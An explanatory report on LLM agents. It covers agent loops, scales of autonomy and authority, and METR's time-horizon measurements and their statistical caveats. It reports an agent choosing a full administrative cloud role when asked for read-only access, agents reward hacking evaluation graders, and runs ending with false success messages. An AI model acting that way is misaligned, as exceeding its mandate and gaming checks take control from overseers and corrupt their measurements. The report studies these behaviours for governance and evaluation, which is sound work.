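# Autonomous AI agents built on language models: forecasting their capabilities and assessing the policy consequences

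## What an autonomous AI agent is

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person and works towards it through a series of actions, with little or no human direction along the way. The general-purpose agents that companies now sell are LLM agents, which are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM takes in text and produces text, and software around it turns some of that output into actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form. An agent can arrange a shoe return by finding the receipt in the customer's email, completing the return form and booking the pickup, rather than just explaining the steps as a chatbot would.

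In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in what became the leading AI textbook, applied the word "agent" to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition covers thermostats, chess engines and self-driving cars. LLM agents differ from these in being general-purpose, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

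### One run, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sketches what might follow. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads those, edits them, and runs the tests again. Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. It comes out of a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for OpenAI's rival product, Codex:

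1. The software assembles a prompt. This holds the user's goal, standing instructions, a description of every tool on offer, and notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates text.
3. That text is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software carries out the request.
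4. The software appends the result (here, the error messages) to the prompt. This is the observation.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, which can now take the errors into account. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times.
6. The loop stops when the model produces a message and no further tool request.

The last step doesn't check that the work is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this kind of loop stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. If that judgement is wrong, the run ends with a message reporting success and code that is still broken. Re-running the tests guards against this, where tests exist. The closing message is also often the least important output, because the changes to the files remain regardless of what it says.

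Codex gives the model a memory of the conversation by including the whole history in each call, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a limit, called its context window, on how much text it can handle in one call. When a run approaches that limit, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this can drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. Typing "don't touch the billing folder" in the first message of a long run is therefore a weaker safeguard than putting the same words in that file, and much weaker than a permission setting that the software enforces.

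The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. Some writers, including Reid and colleagues, use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extras, but the distinction seldom matters for policy, so one word can serve for both. More importantly, the same model can run in very different scaffolds. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the resulting agents may differ hugely, depending on their tools and where they operate. A claim about what "the model" can do is therefore incomplete without a description of the scaffold.

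### From Auto-GPT to trained agents

The current wave of LLM agents dates from 2023, when small open-source projects such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI ran an existing chatbot model in a loop. A user could ask the program to write a pitch deck and send it to five investors, and it would keep working until it succeeded or, far more often, got stuck. This account comes from *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), the report of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The first policy papers also came out in 2023. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al.) urged people to anticipate the harms of such systems before the systems came into wide public use. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.), from OpenAI, proposed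 rating systems by "agenticness", the degree to which they can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". By August 2026, the deployment that Chan and colleagues anticipated had arrived, and Reid and colleagues described organisations using agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products.

The change came partly from better scaffolds, but more from training. The models inside the 2023 agents were trained mainly to continue text and answer questions. Developers have since trained models to do an agent's work, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives the model many tasks whose outcomes a program can check, lets it attempt them repeatedly, and adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that passed more likely. Software tasks are close to ideal for this because a test suite can grade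 an attempt in seconds at almost no cost. Reid and colleagues credit such training for much of the rapid improvement since late 2024, which is clearest in the length of the programming tasks that agents can finish.

The same account predicts where agents should lag. Reid and colleagues name legal work, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the result, and long-range planning, where no answer key exists and early mistakes compound. The explanation was fitted to the pattern after the fact, and no experiment isolates it. In 2024, Toner and colleagues attributed the gains at that time to better underlying models in general. Forecasters can still use the explanation by considering how easily a machine could check a task's result before they consider how hard the task is.

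### Capability, reliability, autonomy, authority

Discussions of agents tend to run these four together, although each can change while the others stay put.

Capability is what an agent can do at its best under given conditions. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly. At their workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues told an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C., and it got both the book and the branch wrong. On two earlier tries, it had once found the right book but sent it to the wrong branch, and once completed the whole task correctly. The agent could do the task, but not reliably. That agent is long obsolete, but longer tasks still give agents more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the whole task, a task of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of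 the time, or about 37%. Real agents can beat this figure because the loop returns errors to the model and gives it a chance to repair them, but they can repair only the errors they detect.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Developers can also let a weak agent work with little supervision if its task is narrow enough.

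An agent's authority is what it may use or change, such as files, accounts, money and other people's systems. Feng and colleagues describe a similar idea, which they call agency, and distinguish it from autonomy with an example. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might process figures in the background all day with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy but can affect almost nothing. Another agent might have many tools but little autonomy, because it keeps stopping to ask the user for feedback.

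An agent's authority also has two layers. Reid and colleagues use "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and "authorisation" for its mandate from the person or organisation it acts for. An agent can therefore attempt actions it has no mandate for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, which nobody had authorised. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

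Different people control these properties. Training largely determines an agent's capability and reliability, a product team can change its autonomy with a default setting, and its authority depends on whoever gives it credentials.

### Two ways of grading agents

Toner and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, with no sharp line between agents and other systems. They give four characteristics that make a system more agentic. It pursues more complex and longer-term goals, and it operates in more complex environments, where more can happen and events are harder to model. It also plans independently and adapts instead of following steps someone specified beforehand, and it acts directly instead of giving a person information or advice to act on. In their cyber example, a chatbot that advises a hacker is near the bottom of the scale, a system that wins a staged hacking contest by itself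 is higher, and one that plans and carries out a real intrusion from a single instruction is high on all four characteristics.

This measures how agent-like a system is overall, and it mixes what the system can do (handle a hard goal, cope with a messy environment) with how someone has set it up (whether it acts or only advises). It is therefore useful for describing where the technology is going, but less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a person could have intervened.

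Feng and colleagues grade only the second of these. Engineers have used graded scales of automation for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the levels below to sort agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues base their levels on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does during a run |
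|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent; can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads; may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a credential or wants a consequential action signed off |
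| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs; has an emergency off-switch and no other control |

A higher autonomy level does not necessarily mean an agent is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval from a user. If the user is willing to click, the two pose about the same risks.

The scale is hard to apply. Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes some threshold. An agent that passes unaided is level 5. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which is largely capability, and they define autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. It is unclear how the test should rate an agent that could work alone but whose developers built it to consult the user at every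 turn. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores the code that runs the agent without running the agent, which takes fewer resources and is safer. Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not capture how agent and user interact in practice, which seems right. Neither method yet settles how to measure autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a rival scale, modelled on the car industry's levels of automated driving. It runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or body it serves) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They also grade an agent's effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and its generality, so each agent gets a profile of four separate ratings.

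### Four test cases

Suppose a script runs at two every morning, copies a folder and deletes backups older than a month. No person is involved, so judged only by the user's role, as Feng and colleagues define it, the script looks like level 5. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it is A.0, because it does exactly what its author dictated. The ratings differ because the first scale measures whether a person is present and the second measures whether the system decides anything for itself. Neither group would call the script an AI agent. Chan and colleagues made much the same point about factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator and which they class as autonomous but without agency. Adding a single call to a language model to summarise the night's log would still not make the script an agent on the test that Reid and colleagues use, because there would be no loop in which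 results alter the next action. The script can still do damage, for example if a folder name is wrong.

A chatbot that searches the web is a borderline case. If it runs one search and summarises the results, it does little more than a search engine. If it reads the results, revises its query and searches again until it has an answer, it has the full loop and is an LLM agent, though a modest one. On the CSET characteristics, it rates reasonably well on planning but poorly on direct action, since it only provides information for a person to use. Its authority is also narrow, because it can read public pages but not change them. Giving the same chatbot access to the user's email account would greatly increase its authority without changing the model.

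A coding agent that asks before each command is capable and acts directly on files, but its autonomy is low by design. Its level is less clear, because the agent makes the plan, which suggests level 3 or 4, while the user approves every action, which suggests level 1. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's old default, which worked this way and required approval for every file edit and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans to a mode in which a second program reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It did so partly because users had been approving 97% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure does not prove that people had stopped reading them, but it does suggest that autonomy in practice was already higher than the design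 implied. The switch raised the autonomy of many agents in one week without a new model, so a forecast of capability alone would have missed the change.

The last case is a team of agents run by another agent. In coding products, a lead agent already splits a job into parts, starts a worker for each, and collects the results. Reid and colleagues found little deliberate coordination between agents elsewhere in industry as of mid-2026. Each worker is an agent by any of the definitions above. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the request as the user, human or AI, so a worker that checks in constantly with the lead agent could sit at level 2 while no human sees any of the exchange. In Claude Code, even the lead agent gets back only a summary of what a worker did. For governance, the level that matters is the one between the whole team and a person. Authority also needs to be traced down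 through the team. Reid and colleagues hold that a worker should generally receive only a subset of the permissions of the agent that started it, and they warn that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as if someone had already approved it.

### The people around an agent

Shavit and colleagues sort the people and firms around an agent system into a few standard roles, however many agents it contains. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and operates the system that uses the model, which includes writing its standing instructions, connecting its tools and providing the interface. The user starts a run and gives it a goal. Third parties are people and firms that the agent deals with or affects, possibly without their consent.

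A firm can hold several roles or share one with other firms. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant built on GPT-4. OpenAI is the developer. OpenAI and the company that makes the app are both deployers, because OpenAI runs the model and some of the tools, while the app company writes the instructions and the email template. The customer who wants a meeting is the user, and anyone who receives an invitation is a third party.

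Some critics think that calling software an "agent" absolves its developers of responsibility. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate questions. For example, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and this doesn't imply that the employee lacked agency. The researchers chose the word to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do.

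It is easier to say that people are responsible for an agent's actions than to divide that responsibility among them. In a hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any action, the user could have withheld the power to spend money, and the airline could have required a human to consent to the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, but they leave open which one.

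## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

The most widely quoted measure of what an agent can do is its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent has a predicted 50% (or sometimes 80%) chance of success. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most AI benchmarks produce a percentage that means little to anyone who hasn't studied the questions. METR instead timed people on the same tasks as the agent and expressed the agent's performance in hours of human work. Converting an agent's results into a time horizon takes several steps, and critics have challenged most of them.

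### Timing people

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier. Each task comes with a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

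METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by ratios, so someone who takes twice as long as usual cancels out someone who takes half as long.

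METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human completion times, for example because too few people succeeded. These estimates are concentrated among the longer tasks, and the length of task the best agents can finish now falls in that range.

The people METR times are also new to each problem. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knew the project would probably need less time than METR's human timings suggest.

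### Running the agent

METR connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times independently on every task in the main suite. Earlier measurements typically used eight runs. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and reviewers have to check for cheating.

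The scaffold can change the measured horizon. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used platform called Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These shifts are small compared with the margins of error, and METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for only two of the five models.

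### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of how often the agent passed it. It summarises them with a curve:

success probability = logistic(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, b is the slope, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and logistic(0) is 0.5. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the agent's odds of success by e⁻ᵇ, so a larger b means that success falls away faster as tasks get longer. (METR uses natural logarithms, which rescales b and changes nothing else.)

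METR picks the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit. To estimate the margin of error for h, it repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve each time, and measures how much h varies.

Anyone can recover b from a published pair of horizons. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. So:

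1.386 = b × log₂(137/25) = b × 2.454, which gives b ≈ 0.565

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes:

0.565 × log₂(137/480) = 0.565 × (−1.809) = −1.022, and logistic(−1.022) ≈ 0.26

The model has about a one in four chance of finishing a task three and a half times as long as its horizon. The same formula gives it a 94% chance on a five-minute task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be about half a minute long.

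That last figure is an extrapolation from the formula. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because, it says, measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. Even the 80% horizon warrants some caution. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as something of an afterthought. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. When an agent improves on tasks it usually fails, the whole curve can flatten, which lowers the agent's 80% horizon.

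The curve is also flatter than it would be if an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, as in the earlier calculation with 100 steps at 99% each. In that case, GPT-5's success rate would halve with each additional 137 minutes of task length. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25, and its chance of finishing an eight-hour task would be 9% instead of 26%. One possible reason for the difference is that mistakes become less likely once a run is well under way. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the long tasks an agent passes are mostly the ones that happen to suit it. A single horizon curve doesn't show at what point in a task agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's repeated runs to investigate these explanations, but its results on whether the risk rises or falls during a task depend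 on the assumption that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were roughly one-fifth as long.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with the suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had completed timed baselines for only five of those 31. Some old estimates changed a lot, with GPT-5's rising from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. These differences came mainly from the change in tasks,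 since the models compared were mostly the same.

The table gives METR's 50% horizons up to May 2026. The first five rows come from the January release, before METR corrected a modelling mistake in March that had modestly inflated recent models' horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
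| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because the suite was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, few remain to show where its success rate drops below half. By the time METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were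 unreliable. Still, the uncertainty is small compared with the rise since 2023. The bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the top of the interval for GPT-4.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports its main results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

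If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as the November update estimates, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original estimate of seven months. But doubling times are only comparable if they cover the same period and the same tasks. The November figure, about 110 days, falls between the two that METR found in January, which were 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Putting these estimates in order of publication would make progress seem to speed up and slow down for reasons unrelated to the models.

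### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, and the agent may take a different amount of time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, since an agent could run all night on a task it will never finish.

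An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time, the agent passed about a third of the tasks on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. For a user with a particular job, the 50% figure is therefore a starting estimate. The chance of success is lower if the agent has already failed the job twice, and higher if it has done similar jobs reliably.

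The horizon measures how agents do on self-contained, clearly specified tasks that a program can score, though many people read it as covering all work. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can grade, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. METR's 2025 paper found that agents did worse on its "messier" tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update added some tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were weaker on them.

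METR doesn't add together the lengths of separate tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. For METR, a multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### Cheating

An agent might satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, with keywords, and by hand. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

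The measured horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating was treated. Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice is obviously right for measuring capability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, but the run provides no evidence that it could.

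The upper figure of 270 hours is also far outside the data, since no task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. It is the point where the fitted curve would cross 50% if extended to at least nine times the length of the longest task. This estimate rises steeply when the pass rate on the longest tasks is high. The lower figure is better supported by the tasks, but it may penalise the agent for taking a shortcut on tasks it could have done without one. Either figure would be misleading if quoted without its scoring rule.

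### How much the analysis matters

In a March 2026 research note examining its own choices, METR (2026) found that the largest source of uncertainty was which tasks happen to be in the suite. This alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the published intervals already include it.

The intervals do not account for other choices, such as the shape of the curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail trivial ones, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR illustrated this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered agent was strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR tried about a dozen alternative curves,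 and the reasonable ones reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A simpler version of the original, with one slope for all models, predicted held-out results best.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which involve improving machine learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model is especially good at this kind of problem. If so, the published horizon of 12 hours partly reflects how many such problems METR happened to include.

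The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. One statistical correction suggests that 50% horizons for the best models should be about 30% shorter, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

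*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR drops the attempts in which people failed, and those people would often have needed longer to finish the task. Accounting for those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

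The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every human time 40% too short also makes every horizon 40% too short, so the ratio between last year's horizon and this year's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler names one that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. For now, the growth rate is much better established than any single model's horizon.

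### Does an hour of human time always mean the same thing?

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. They then looked at how that difficulty changes with human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance.

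Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold. Their curves also predict held-out results better than METR's do.

This mostly affects how to read the early part of the series. Much of the increase from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the range where extra minutes added little difficulty. More recent doublings are easier to compare with each other, at least up to the length of the tasks in the old suite. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially.

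In its March note, METR listed this kind of model among the things it had not yet explored, and judged it unlikely to move the estimates outside their intervals. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what a jump from one horizon to another means. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against human time next to the horizons, which would let readers check how the two are related in any new set of tasks. This seems especially worthwhile for the longer tasks in METR's November update, because the older data don't show whether doubling a task from 50 to 100 hours makes it harder for an agent by the usual amount.

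Researchers also disagree about the shape of the trend. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data on AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR had seen no sign of growth levelling off. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four statistical models that fit the newer data equally well but give very different forecasts, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for any one of them.

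### Whether very long tasks are really long

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning as it reaches weeks and months. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little more easily, though the parts still affect each other. A month-long project usually benefits from being divided up, and projects that take years of labour nearly always have separate pieces and milestones. Cotra compares them to a primary school maths test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

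If this were completely true, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software projects of any size. Some agents would plan the work and assign pieces of it, others would do those pieces, and written records would replace a human team's memory. The horizon would eventually stop being informative, because a 1,000-hour project would be little harder than the 80-hour pieces inside it.

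Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that the task list doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that workers don't need that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do much more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate. Agents had already completed a few projects that would take a person weeks or months, including a C compiler, though Cotra notes that these were extremely well specified.

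METR doesn't count a set of independent problems, such as a maths test, as one long task. This rule doesn't settle how to count projects that one person would do in sequence but a team could divide with some effort. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would work. A project that divides cleanly would then count as short, however many hours of labour it contained, while a mathematician's year spent on a single conjecture would still count as a year.

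## From benchmark success to dependable work

A company that wants the same job done correctly every day cannot rely on an agent that succeeds only half the time. Its jobs also have vaguer instructions and messier files than benchmark tasks, and often no program can check whether the result is right. In the autumn of 2026, several organisations published data on how much these differences matter.

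### How small errors add up

In the earlier example, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time had only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. If the agent corrects half of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and it finishes 61% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten, it finishes 90% of the time. Giving an agent a good way to check its work can therefore help as much as making the underlying model far more accurate.

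In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to time horizons, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord assumed that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every minute's worth of human work, so the chance of success halves at regular intervals, like a radioactive sample:

success probability = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and T is the agent's 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the longest task at which the agent reaches a success rate p, which is T × log₂(1/p). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

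80% horizon = 40 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 13 hours

99% horizon = 40 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes

On this model, an agent that succeeds at 50% of tasks requiring a week's work is 99% reliable only on tasks requiring about half an hour or less.

The model also implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64%. Measured success rates fall more gradually. The table compares Ord's model with METR's logistic curve, with the slope implied by the GPT-5 horizons that tdo quoted. The last column shows a mixture of tasks that all follow Ord's model, half with a T of 160 hours and half with a T of 10 hours.

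| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with GPT-5's slope | Mixture of easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 36% | 36% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 24% | 25% |

METR's curve gives shorter horizons at high success rates. With GPT-5's slope, the 40-hour agent has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours instead of 13, and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes instead of 35. Part of this difference comes from a fitting mistake that made all of METR's curves slightly too shallow, which METR corrected in March 2026.

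The mixture matches METR's curve closely, although every task in it has a constant failure rate. Differences between tasks alone can therefore produce the gradual decline, even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as a run goes on. In the mixture, an eight-hour job has a 97% chance of success if it is easy and 57% if it is hard. The average of 77% is 20 points off in both cases, so someone deciding whether to delegate a job would learn more from which kind it is than from how long it is.

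### Delegated work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish real work delegated by OpenAI's researchers without human intervention. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

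These rates also fall more gradually than Ord's model predicts. Squaring the October figure of 46% gives 21% for tasks twice as long, well below the 35% that OpenAI estimated. The same calculation for March gives 5%, compared with an estimate of 13%.

A September post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company first made such estimates. An AI system classified each session as a success or a failure and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated the method before November, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

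In the September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because that rate counts only tasks that agents finished unaided, and an agent that needs a correction halfway through can still be a useful intern.

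The average hides large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Task length may explain some of this difference, since one kind of job may take longer than the other.

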